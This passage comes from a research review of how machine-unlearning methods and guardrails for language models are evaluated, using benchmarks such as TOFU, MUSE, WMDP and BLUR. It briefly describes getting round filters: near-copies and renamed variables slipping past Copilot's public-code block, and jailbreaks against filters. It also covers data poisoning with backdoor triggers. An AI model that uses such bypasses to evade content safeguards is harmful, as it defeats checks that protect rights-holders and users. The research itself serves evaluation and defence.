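GUARD fails in the opposite direction. Its score of 109.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.985, so nearly every forget article looks less familiar than nearly every unseen one. The unchanged weights alone would have scored −99.8, so the evaluation must have included GUARD's changes to the model's word choices. The output filter's evaluation covered only the model behind the filter, so the two rows don't measure quite the same thing.

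Failing PrivLeak doesn't distinguish guardrails from weight edits. None of the eight edits that Lee and colleagues tested on News scored in the passing range of −5 to 5. One of them, task vectors, scored −99.8, the same as the filter. It trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Gradient ascent came closest to passing, at 5.2, but its utility was zero. A ruined model assigns similarly low probabilities to everything, so its probabilities don't show which articles it was trained on. Gibberish can also pass TOFU's forget quality test. Scores for ruined models vary between papers. Deng and colleagues report 17.0 for gradient ascent.

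PrivLeak has other weaknesses. It requires the probability of every token in a given text, which a company that sends users only finished answers need not reveal. Without those probabilities, the honest but curious user whom Thaker and colleagues had in mind could not run the test on a filtered model. A company or an auditor with access to the model could, but would also need a retrained model and unseen text from the same source.

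The dates of the articles may matter too. If the forget articles were older than the holdout articles, a model might find their events more familiar without having trained on them. Deng and colleagues cite this problem, along with variation between data splits, as a reason for caution about PrivLeak on News. The warning is fair for membership tests in general, but dates probably explain little here, because Lee and colleagues split the articles at random and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47 is close to the 0.5 expected if the sets are alike. Small differences in dates could push a method across the limit of 5 but could hardly produce a score of −99.8.

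Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, can partly undo a weight edit, so a model that passes at full precision might not pass after quantization.

### An unchanged model that passes PrivLeak

GUARD-IT, introduced by Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, passed all four criteria on News without changing any weights. It is unrelated to GUARD. It sorts the forget documents into clusters by topic and records the model's average activations for each cluster at one layer. When a question resembles a cluster, GUARD-IT takes that cluster's average, removes the part it shares with retained text, and subtracts the rest from the model's activations. It then rescales the result to the activations' original length, so only their direction changes. It leaves the activations unchanged for unrelated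 questions.

On News, GUARD-IT scores 19.9 on verbatim text, 0.7 on forget questions, 55.3 on retained questions and −1.0 on PrivLeak. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content is still in the model's parameters, and that removing the stored vectors restores the original model. Passing PrivLeak therefore doesn't prove that content has been removed, and neither does a low ROUGE-L score.

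This is less surprising because GUARD-IT has an adjustable strength. At zero strength, PrivLeak is the original model's −99.8. As the strength increases, the forget articles look less familiar, and the effect can overshoot, making them look less familiar than unseen text. This happened on four of five membership tests on TOFU, and an attacker who knew this could reverse the rule. If strong settings overshoot on News too, some setting in between must give a score near zero. Turani and colleagues used a strength of 1.0 on News and 0.8 on Books, where PrivLeak was −25.5, well outside the accepted range.

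They also compared GUARD-IT with a plain refusal on TOFU. Both used the same detector to decide which questions to act on, but GUARD-IT changed the model's activations, while the plain refusal added an instruction to refuse. On the set of two authors, forget quality was 0.77 with the changed activations and 0.003 with the instruction. Turani and colleagues use this difference to distinguish effective unlearning from a guardrail, since only changing the activations brings the model's probabilities close to a retrained model's. This distinction may be useful to a company that never releases its weights.

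### A ruined model and a selective one can score alike

Turani and colleagues also point out that MUSE doesn't measure fluency. A model that can no longer write sentences scores zero on both forgetting criteria, and so does a model that has lost only the targeted knowledge.

Answers that Deng and colleagues collected on TOFU illustrate the problem. When asked what an invented author's father did for a living, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated the fragment "archivi" over and over, while the output filter replied "I'm not sure." The correct answer is that the father is a civil engineer. Neither reply shares a word with that answer, so ROUGE-L is zero for both.

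MUSE measures damage to a model only through its utility score. That score is enough to detect the damage from gradient ascent, which answers no retained questions either, but it would not detect a model that writes normally about retained subjects and produces gibberish about forgotten ones. Turani and colleagues found such a case on TOFU, using a separate classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to be clean text. They combined gradient ascent with training on retained data to make Llama-3.1-8B forget 5% of the authors. Utility barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62, and the forgetting score was nearly perfect at 0.99, but the clean-text score for answers about the forgotten authors fell from 0.86 to 0.05. Without the classifier, this would have ranked as the best result in their comparison for that model and forget set.

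On MUSE's Books corpus, all five weight edits in Turani and colleagues' table score zero on both forgetting criteria. Their utility ranges from 0 to 52.7, compared with 66.9 for the original model and 74.5 for the retrained one. Turani and colleagues call this pattern "collapse". The term clearly fits gradient ascent, which has zero utility, but it seems too strong for BLUR, which scores 52.7 and so keeps most of the original model's utility. BLUR's MUSE scores would be the same whether it refused questions about the novels, invented answers or wrote nonsense.

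The same doubt applies to GUARD-IT. A fluent model that guessed should share some words with the reference answers, but GUARD-IT scores only 0.7 on the News questions, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. Its strength there was also several times the 0.2 or 0.3 that Turani and colleagues used for Llama models on TOFU, and on the smallest of those models, strengths of 0.3 and above noticeably reduced the clean-text score. Utility can't show whether the News answers are fluent, because GUARD-IT doesn't intervene on most retained questions. Its verbatim score of 19.9, close to the retrained model's 20.8, is some evidence in its favour, since a model that produced gibberish when continuing an article would be unlikely to share that many words with the original.

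### An earlier filter built to test a definition

Before most of these benchmarks existed, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a filter to criticise the common practice of counting a text as memorised only if the model reproduces it exactly. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, they built a filter that prevents memorisation under this definition almost by construction, then showed that the model still leaked its training data.

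Before the model generates each token, the MemFree filter checks whether that token would complete a run of tokens that appears in the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, so the model has to choose a different one. To make the check fast, MemFree stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that was not stored. The Bloom filter for an 800-gigabyte training set took up 1.6 gigabytes. Much of the space was saved by storing only runs that occur more than once, so MemFree is not guaranteed to block runs that occur only once.

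When exact copying was blocked, the models produced near-copies. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", but left the rest of the passage unchanged.

Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot, which has an option to block suggestions that match public code. With the option on, Copilot correctly stopped when given the opening lines of a well-known function from the video game Quake. When they translated the variable names into French, it wrote out the rest of the function with French names. When they put a comment symbol at the start of each line, it reproduced the whole function as a comment.

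Even without a filter, including near-copies up to doubled the number of passages counted as memorised. Ippolito and colleagues caution that their threshold for a near-copy is imprecise and may include some passages that a human reader wouldn't.

MUSE's verbatim score avoids the simplest version of this problem because ROUGE-L counts partial overlap. If a model changes two words in a 20-word sentence, the output still scores 0.9. But a faithful French translation of a BBC article would score close to zero, although it conveys the same information. Deng and colleagues' idealised output filter would block the translation too, since they assumed that it recognises forbidden content in any form. A real filter that searched only for exact matches would let through both the altered sentence and the translation, and MUSE would penalise it only for the altered sentence.

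## Questions that mix forbidden and permitted material

Guardrails score well partly because the benchmarks' forbidden and permitted questions are usually easy to tell apart. Thaker and colleagues argue in the *Position* paper that weight edits benefit from the same weakness, because an algorithm can score well by acting as a classifier. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also warns that using separate sets of forbidden and permitted questions makes unlearning look more successful than it is.

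Real questions are harder to sort into forbidden and permitted. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) use the example of a person asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a biological weapon, so it isn't clear how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer. They propose testing models on questions that involve both kinds of material.

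### Two authors in one prompt

The simplest version joins two TOFU questions into a numbered list. In Thaker and colleagues' example, the first question asks for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, and the answer is Nikolai Abilov, from the forget set. The second asks for the full name of the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953, and the answer is Adwoa Ampomah, from the retain set.

| Model | Answer about the forgotten author | Answer about the retained author |
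|---|---|---|
| Retrained | No name, and a wrong genre (historical fiction) | Adwoa Ampomah |
| Preference optimisation | Refusal | Refusal |
| ECO | Nikolai Abilov | Adwoa Ampomah |

The retrained model invents something about the first author and names the second correctly. The model trained with preference optimisation responds to both questions with a single reply, "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO, the guardrail that scrambles any prompt its classifier flags, classifies the whole prompt as permitted and answers both questions.

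Thaker and colleagues then ran many such pairs, with forgotten authors from the 10% set. They scored only the answer to the permitted question, asked once alone and once paired with a forbidden one. Preference optimisation and ECO both did much worse on the pairs. Both tended to refuse the whole prompt, so the example in which ECO answered everything isn't typical of its errors. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, although it scored lower than the other two methods did on permitted questions alone. Thaker and colleagues call this consistency an unexpected benefit of a method that looks weaker on the standard test.

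The benefit may be smaller than it seems. The score does not cover answers about the forgotten author, so a model that had forgotten very little and answered both questions would still be scored as perfectly stable. The gradient-ascent model was also trained on the forget data for only one pass.

### A harmless question with one suspicious option

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues changed the permitted questions, which are multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In each one, they replaced a randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the virus might have become a correct answer. The question and the right option stayed the same, so the change shouldn't make any question harder.

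Making one of the wrong options a virus made the questions much harder for RMU. Its accuracy fell by about 28 points across MMLU, to near chance, and by nearly 30 points in college biology. The drops in college chemistry and virology were smaller, but RMU had already reduced virology accuracy almost to chance. A variant of RMU with adversarial training, meant to make the unlearning more robust, fell below chance in every category. The unedited Zephyr-7B generally improved, as expected, because a virus is rarely a plausible answer to a question about algebra, for example. Ruling it out and guessing among the other three options gives 33% accuracy instead of 25%.

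The new option did not hurt the original model's performance, so unlearning must have caused the drop. A likely reason is that RMU's training disturbs the activations for hazardous text but not those for Wikipedia text. The model can easily achieve this by reacting to terms that are common in hazardous text and rare in Wikipedia, and nothing in the training teaches it that "SARS-CoV-2" can also appear in a harmless algebra question. Later tokens in a prompt draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a single disturbed option can affect the final choice of letter. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in the input. Its proposed defence adds a little random noise to the activations for retained text during training, so that the model learns to tolerate such disturbances.

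RMU therefore behaves somewhat like a keyword filter, although it edits the model's weights. An output filter would do better than RMU and pass this test, because the unchanged model picks a letter, which contains nothing to block. An input filter that searched for virus names would fail.

### BLUR: mixed questions for four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the *Position* paper, developed both ideas into a benchmark called BLUR. It covers TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Each mixed prompt has a forbidden question followed by a permitted one:

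- For TOFU, 400 prompts each combine a forgotten author with a retained one.
- For Who's Harry Potter, 200 questions about the books, written by the language model Claude, each precede a question about one of ten other fiction series.
- For WMDP, they turned the biology and chemistry questions into open ones and paired them with questions from a pool of 713 on seven college subjects.
- For RWKU, 1,702 questions about the famous people precede questions on unrelated subjects, such as car brands.

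The comparison covered five unlearning methods, all of which edit the model's weights, and included no guardrails. Four were gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original's. The fifth was SCRUB, which trains a model to agree with the original on retained data and disagree with it on forget data.

The score, ROUGE-L recall, measures what share of the original model's answer to the permitted question reappears, in order, in the edited model's answer. Each cell gives the score for the permitted question alone, then the score when a forbidden question precedes it.

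| Method | TOFU | Who's Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| NPO + KL | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.11 |

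Outside TOFU, adding the forbidden question cut every score by half or more. In one WMDP example, the model trained with gradient ascent and the KL penalty still gave a recognisable version of Euler's theorem, mixed with some nonsense, when asked about it alone. When the same question followed one about cloning part of a norovirus, the model's answer contained nothing about the theorem.

Some of the drop may not be due to unlearning, and BLUR doesn't report this score for the original model, which would help to check. In the same example, the original model answered both questions but stated the theorem quite differently each time, so it would have scored well below 1 against its own earlier answer.

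On TOFU, gradient ascent is stable again, but this is because its answers to permitted questions are already bad without a forbidden question added. It has the lowest score of the five on permitted questions alone. Hu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the more improbable the original model finds a text. The original model's own answers to the permitted questions have a perplexity of about 1.1, compared with about 163 for the gradient-ascent model's answers.

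Hu and colleagues conclude that simple approaches do better on average than more recent ones. Averaged over the four benchmarks, gradient ascent with the KL penalty scores 0.176 on the mixed questions. Plain gradient ascent, SCRUB and NPO with the penalty all score between 0.147 and 0.150, and plain NPO scores 0.140. So only one simple method has a noticeable lead, and part of that lead may come from forgetting less. On WMDP and RWKU, both versions of NPO removed more of the original answers to forbidden questions than either version of gradient ascent.

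BLUR's second test also replaces wrong answers with terms from the forget data, but it uses a list of terms instead of just one. In one example, a wrong answer to an algebra question becomes "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. RMU's accuracy on MMLU falls from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy changes by less than two points for gradient ascent, NPO, NPO with the penalty and SCRUB, and it rises for three of these four. Keyword sensitivity is therefore a problem with RMU and perhaps its relatives, but not with weight edits in general. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods directly lower the probability of such terms, which makes the swapped option easier to reject. RMU's drop is also much smaller than the 28 points in the earlier experiment, possibly because most terms on the list are rarer in the forget data than "SARS-CoV-2".

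### Three grades of relearning data

BLUR also includes texts for training an unlearned model further, to see whether forgotten answers return. None of the texts contains the answers, and they come in three grades:

- The high grade is loosely related to the forget set, such as a passage about Harry Potter as a character.
- The middle grade covers a permitted subject: wizards and magic in general for Who's Harry Potter, college biology for WMDP, and car brands for RWKU.
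- The low grade is 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, the meaningless text that designers use to fill a page.

TOFU has no such texts because its people are invented and it is hard to say how closely any other text relates to them. The scores below measure how much of the original model's answers to forbidden questions reappears.

| Benchmark and method | Before | After low grade | After middle grade | After high grade |
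|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Who's Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Who's Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
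| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Relearning on text more closely related to the forgotten material generally recovers more of it. On RWKU, relearning on the meaningless text lowers the score for all three methods, although Hu and colleagues say that relearning raises it in every case.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge has returned. After unlearning on WMDP with gradient ascent or NPO, models produced text with a perplexity above 100. Further training on almost any text might make their answers more normal, and so more similar to the original model's. On RWKU, text about car brands raised NPO's score slightly more than text about films and celebrities did, which is hard to explain as recovered knowledge of famous people. BLUR also doesn't include a retrained model for comparison, so it is unclear how much a model without the knowledge would gain from the same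 texts.

### The separability score

BLUR's mixed-question score has the same gap as the earlier paired test, because it covers only the permitted half of the answer. A model that answered both questions in full would do well. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, score both halves. They put each pair to the model in both orders and compute

SEPS = max(RIS − FIS, 0)

RIS is the average score for the permitted answers, and FIS is the average for the forbidden ones. Each combines word overlap, similarity in meaning to the answer before unlearning, and a grade from a language model. A model that answers everything might have an RIS and FIS of 0.95, which gives a SEPS of 0, and a model that refuses everything also has a SEPS near 0 because both averages are near 0. A SEPS near 1 requires a model to answer the permitted question and withhold the answer to the forbidden one.

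Jeung and colleagues tested ten weight-editing methods on TOFU. On the 1% forget set, the five designed to produce unpredictable answers had SEPS scores between 0.02 and 0.04, and the five designed to produce refusals scored between 0.16 and 0.28. One method in the first group, which trains the model towards random word choices on forget data, had a SEPS of 0.04 even though it did very well when questions were asked separately, scoring 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting. None of the seven methods tested on MUSE's news articles had a SEPS above 0.01.

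The two groups fail differently. In the first, adding a forbidden question lowers the permitted answer's score to the level of a forbidden one. Models trained to refuse tend to answer whichever question comes first and refuse the second. They do this even when both questions are permitted, and the second then scores lower than a forbidden question asked alone. So a model can fail a mixed prompt just because its training never included two questions at once. This may also explain some failures in the paired TOFU test and in BLUR, since neither checked how the models handled two permitted questions.

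Jeung and colleagues then trained a model on mixed prompts, teaching it to answer the permitted question and reply "I don't know" to the forbidden one. This method, MP-IDK, had the highest SEPS of all twelve methods on every set, with 0.550 on the 1% set, 0.457 on the 5% set and 0.257 on the 10% set. But it left the forbidden answers more probable than any other method did. On the 1% set, the model still gave the true answers a probability of 0.77 per token, compared with 0.09 after gradient ascent combined with training on retained data. The highest-scoring model had therefore learned when to refuse, with little sign that it had lost the forbidden knowledge.

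Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later adopted the score in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*. They freeze the model's weights and train small gates that turn down about 1% of the neurons in each layer's feed-forward block. They report separability scores of 0.325, 0.225 and 0.253 on the three forget sets, higher than all ten older weight edits. Their table omits MP-IDK, which scored higher on every set, although by only 0.004 on the largest. Their method still beats MP-IDK on the two larger sets if the separability score is averaged with utility and forgetting on separate questions. Zhang and colleagues also name several prompting methods as baselines, but leave them out of this comparison.

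### A filter that splits the prompt

Only the first of these tests on mixed prompts included a guardrail, ECO. An ordinary output filter would clearly fail. The original model's reply to the question about Astana and Accra contains the name Nikolai Abilov, so the filter would replace the whole reply, including the permitted answer.

This is easy to fix, because the mixed prompts in BLUR and SEPS are numbered lists. A system could split the prompt at the numbers, send each question to the unchanged model separately, filter each reply and join the results. This would take only a few lines of code beyond the name search. Since the name search makes almost no mistakes on single TOFU questions, the forbidden score would be close to 0 and the permitted score would be close to the original model's, which is nearly perfect. SEPS would then be near 1, compared with 0.550 for the best weight edit.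 This is an estimate, because none of these papers tried such a system.

Hu and colleagues admit that their mixed prompts are simple concatenations. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, use a harder format, in which one natural question asks about a forgotten author and a retained one. A system would need a language model to split such a question, which seems feasible. Their own method, EASE, avoids splitting. It leaves the original model's weights unchanged and corrects its word scores as it writes:

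corrected score = original score − β⁻ · (deletion score) + β⁺ · (compensation score)

A small assistant model trained on the forget set and on similar retained examples supplies the deletion score. A second assistant, trained only on the retained examples, supplies the compensation score, which restores what the deletion score removed by mistake. The two β values set the strength of each correction. On the mixed questions, EASE leaked 22.2% less forbidden content than the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, which also corrects word scores with an assistant model. Good results on mixed questions therefore don't require changing the original weights.

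Cong and colleagues also argue that refusing the forbidden part can be the wrong goal, because retained data sometimes supports the same answer. Suppose a retrained model would give a set of suppressed answers a total probability of ρ, and the unlearning method allows them at most α. If α is smaller than ρ, the two models' answer distributions differ by at least ρ − α, where the difference is the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of answers. For example, if a retrained model would give one of the suppressed answers 60% of the time and a filter allows one 5% of the time, the gap is at least 0.55. A filter that splits prompts and refuses the forbidden part would fail a test that measured this gap. Neither BLUR's mixed questions nor SEPS measures it, because they don't compare the answers with a retrained model's.

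BLUR's appendix contains the questions that are hardest to split into forbidden and permitted parts. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they avoided information about Harry Potter and whether they were right about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers avoided Harry Potter, but over 80% scored below 3 on *The Lord of the Rings*. In one case, the gradient-ascent model repeated the question. The original Llama-2-7B is not a strong reference here, since it described the One Ring as "not a physical object".

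Hu and colleagues say it is unclear what a model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should answer. A refusal would score badly on the permitted half. But a guardrail could instruct the unchanged model to discuss the Ring and say that it doesn't know the Wand. If the model complied, it could get full marks on both halves even though its weights still held everything it had learned about Harry Potter.

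## What the guardrail results prove about the metrics, and what they do not

A model with unchanged weights can score well on all four benchmarks when a guardrail is added, though not on every metric and not with the same guardrail each time. The table combines results from Thaker and colleagues and the later *Position* paper with those of Deng, Liu, Zhong, Turani and their colleagues. A guardrail passes a metric here if it meets the benchmark's threshold or, where there is none, does at least as well as the main weight edit in the same comparison. ECO, GUARD and GUARD-IT do more than check text, but they leave the weights unchanged, so they work equally well as controls.

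| Benchmark | Guardrail | Metrics it passed | Metrics it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Two-sentence instruction, Llama-2-7B | Two of four general exams | Familiarity score; the other two exams |
| Harry Potter questions from MUSE | Engineered prefix, Llama-3.2-3B | ROUGE-L on forget and retain questions; MMLU | ROUGE-L on forget questions under attack |
| TOFU | Search for authors' names | Refusal of forget questions; answers to retain questions | Truth ratio, which becomes undefined |
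| TOFU, 2 authors | Output filter, assuming perfect detection | ROUGE-L, if lower is better; model utility | Forget quality |
| TOFU, 2 authors | GUARD | Forget quality; model utility | Forget quality with 10 authors |
| TOFU, paired questions | ECO | ROUGE-L on permitted questions asked alone | ROUGE-L on permitted questions asked with a forbidden one |
| WMDP | Two-step input filter | Accuracy in four neighbouring subjects | Accuracy in biology and cybersecurity; all of MMLU; MT-Bench |
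| WMDP | ECO | Accuracy in all three forget subjects; MMLU | Classifier accuracy without the subject line (first version) |
| MUSE-News | Output filter, assuming perfect detection | Verbatim and knowledge memorisation; utility | PrivLeak |
| MUSE-News | GUARD-IT | Verbatim and knowledge memorisation; utility; PrivLeak | PrivLeak on the Books corpus |

Metrics based on written or multiple-choice answers are the easiest to pass. Forget quality and PrivLeak use the model's probabilities, and the plain output filters failed both. GUARD passed forget quality and GUARD-IT passed both, because these methods change the probabilities as well as the finished text.

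The table somewhat favors guardrails. Thaker and colleagues used different guardrails for different benchmarks, so their results don't show that any one simple guardrail would do well on all of them.

### What a pass proves

Models with guardrails pass several of these metrics even though their weights are unchanged, so those metrics don't measure whether knowledge has been removed. One such model is enough to show this, even if its guardrail is impractical.

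A pass could still be some evidence of removal. How much depends on how often models that kept the knowledge also pass:

odds of removal after a pass = odds before × P(pass | removed) / P(pass | kept)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer gives a new method a 20% chance of having removed the data, and that 90% of models that lost the knowledge pass the test. If only 10% of models that kept the knowledge pass, a pass raises the chance of removal to 69%. If 80% of them pass, a pass raises it only to 22%.

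The guardrail results show that a model can pass an unlearning metric while still having the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They don't show how likely a weight-edited model that kept the knowledge is to pass, because a guardrail hides knowledge differently from an edit. To find out, researchers have to look for hidden knowledge in the edited models.

The guardrail results don't show that weight edits remove nothing. A model can pass an unlearning metric while retaining the knowledge, but it can also pass because the knowledge is absent. For example, a model retrained without the forget set would pass TOFU's forget quality test, and it has no knowledge of the forgotten authors.

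The results also don't show that guardrails protect data as well as weight edits do. The scores in the table mostly come from ordinary questions, and Thaker and colleagues did not test adversarial ones. They suspect that prompts are easier to break because the data is still in the parameters, but they note that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be more robust than prompting or filtering. Later results are mixed. Zhong and colleagues' weight edit resisted attacks much better than the prefix it imitated, while Yang and colleagues found that filters still recognised about 95% of forbidden questions under a jailbreak.

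A guardrail may also need to keep information about the content it is supposed to hide. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) gives the example of a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman. The filter has to recognise Spiderman, so the system would still contain information about him even if a developer removed him from the image generator. GUARD is an extreme case because it stores the forget set itself, which could be a serious problem if a law required a company to delete that data.

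### Guardrails are not unlearning by definition

Guardrails don't attempt to unlearn anything, so one could object that the comparison is unfair. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't meet the formal definitions of unlearning, and add that the same is true of the fine-tuning results published with Who's Harry Potter and TOFU.

Guardrails are more useful for testing a metric because they leave the data in the model's weights. If a guardrailed model still scores as having unlearned the data, the metric is wrong.

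The objection does hold against a different claim. Thaker and colleagues also present guardrails as competitors, which "can achieve unlearning results comparable to finetuning". A reader could take this to mean that a filter does the same job with less compute. But a filter doesn't remove any of the data's influence from the model, so if that is the goal, a leaderboard that ranked filters alongside weight edits would be misleading.

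### If users see only the outputs

Another objection is that guardrails remove nothing, but that this doesn't matter. Thaker and colleagues make the best case for this, arguing that if a model stays behind an interface, both fine-tuning and guardrails could in principle produce outputs that protect the data. They allow that the law may one day require fine-tuning, but think this would need much stricter definitions and tests than exist now. They also acknowledge that users might learn something by comparing a model's answers before and after a deletion.

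European law gives this position some support. Cooper and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. Google had to keep the information out of results in the relevant countries, but didn't necessarily have to delete it from storage. A filter that reliably kept a person's details out of a model's answers would be roughly comparable. But Cooper and colleagues think suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy if the complaint is that a company trained on someone's data without consent.

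Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding an answer is often enough when the goal is only to control what users see. But they argue that training data can affect much more than the answers to questions about it. They call such effects derived capabilities, and give the example of a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, which makes the company's model better at mathematics in general. If the company later has to unlearn the solutions, it could get a perfect forget score by making the model refuse every problem in that dataset, but the model would still be better at all other mathematics.

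Data poisoning is a similar case. An attacker adds training examples that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears, and the developer later tries to make the model unlearn them. The harm comes from the behaviour the examples caused, so it hardly matters whether the model can recite them. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

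Neither example depends on access to the weights, since a user can see through an ordinary interface that a model is good at mathematics or reacts to a trigger. Someone who cares only about behaviour should therefore still want to test more than the answers to forget questions. The two groups do disagree about released weights and about data that must be removed for legal reasons, where good behaviour isn't enough.

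### Baselines tuned to the test

A guardrail can also succeed because of peculiarities of the test, as the name search did on TOFU and the first version of ECO did on WMDP. Thaker and colleagues also needed some trial and error to write their prompts.

Weight edits can also be tuned to the test. TOFU tests forgetting on the questions used to train the edits, or on variations of them. *Position* reports that some published results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, were measured only on the training questions, although the dataset includes separate test questions.

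Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, describe how they chose settings for the methods they trained on WMDP. For RMU on Llama-3-8B, they tried different learning rates and seven values of c, the number that sets how far the activations of hazardous text should move. They kept the combination with the sharpest fall in accuracy on the forget questions and the least damage to MMLU, the two scores that WMDP papers usually report. This procedure is normal, but it would favour an edit that suppresses answers well over one that removes more knowledge and scores slightly worse.

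This reply shows only that both sides tune their methods. A better answer is that tuning doesn't weaken the argument about metrics. However long it took to find the name search, the model behind it retains information about every author, and the combined system gets a nearly perfect score. Tuning is a valid objection to the claim that the guardrail would work on real deletion requests. Doubts about whether guardrails scale to thousands of requests also count against that claim, but not against the argument about metrics.

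Such tuning would be hard to forbid outright. The *Position* paper discusses requiring every method to learn from the supplied forget data, or to ignore the format of the questions. Thaker and colleagues reject both because these rules would exclude filters that work very well in practice.

### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the word "unlearning." They would use it only when the goal is to match a model retrained with a precisely specified dataset left out. They sort other work by its goal, into categories that they admit overlap.

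| Category | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | Make certain answers less probable | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Representation obfuscation | Make the model unreliable on a subject by disturbing its activations | RMU |
| Knowledge editing | Replace one association with another | Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning |
| Behavioural refusal | Train the model to say that it doesn't know | TOFU's preference optimisation |
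| Inference-time intervention | Control the outputs of an unchanged model | Prompts, filters, GUARD |

None of these guarantees a match with the retrained model, so by this standard the best-known weight edits aren't unlearning either.

Yoon and colleagues' main reason for the restriction is that the other goals depend on someone's policy. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If it has to forget Stephen King, someone must decide whether that includes film adaptations of his books. Different developers will decide differently. A list of documents to delete leaves much less room for disagreement. WMDP has no such list, so Yoon and colleagues say that it measures whether a capability is suppressed, rather than unlearning.

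Yoon and colleagues consider several opposing views. Supporters of the broader usage can argue that safety rules and the removal of facts about a person are practical goals that fit the ordinary meaning of "forget". Yoon and colleagues do not object to these goals, but they want names that make clear what a method guarantees.

A more practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for each deletion. Defenders of the retraining standard reply that a standard can be right even when it is hard to meet. A researcher who can't retrain should name the best available substitute and justify it, or claim only that the model no longer outputs the information.

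Some people may also doubt that the retrained model is what anyone wants. It may invent answers where it lacks information, and it may still answer "forgotten" questions because other documents contain the same facts. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but say they concern a different goal. They define unlearning only as removing the influence of the deleted data. That definition does not cover a company's policy that its model should stay silent on a subject whatever the remaining data contains.

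Finally, researchers could keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise as long as each term comes with its own kind of evidence. It also seems more realistic than asking the field to give up a word that people outside it already use. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article on privacy, describes machine unlearning as "selectively removing or suppressing specific data". A regulator who relied on that description might accept either a retrained model or a filter.

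Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish removal from output suppression. Removal means that the data had no effect on the model's parameters, and retraining is the clearest way to achieve it. Output suppression makes certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing removal. They classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as output suppression, whether the method edits the weights or adds a filter. They say these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended.

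They differ from Yoon and colleagues in their opinion of retraining, which they call the "gold standard" only in quotation marks. A developer who retrains must first decide what to leave out, and that choice can be arbitrary. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman could still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while a filter for everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would exclude far more than anyone intended.

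Removal also doesn't guarantee that the unwanted output will stop. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him because the training data contained people's own photographs of the character.

Together with the guardrail results, this means that an output-failure metric can be wrong in both directions, because an unchanged model with a filter can pass and a model retrained without the data can fail.

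### Do edited models merely suppress?

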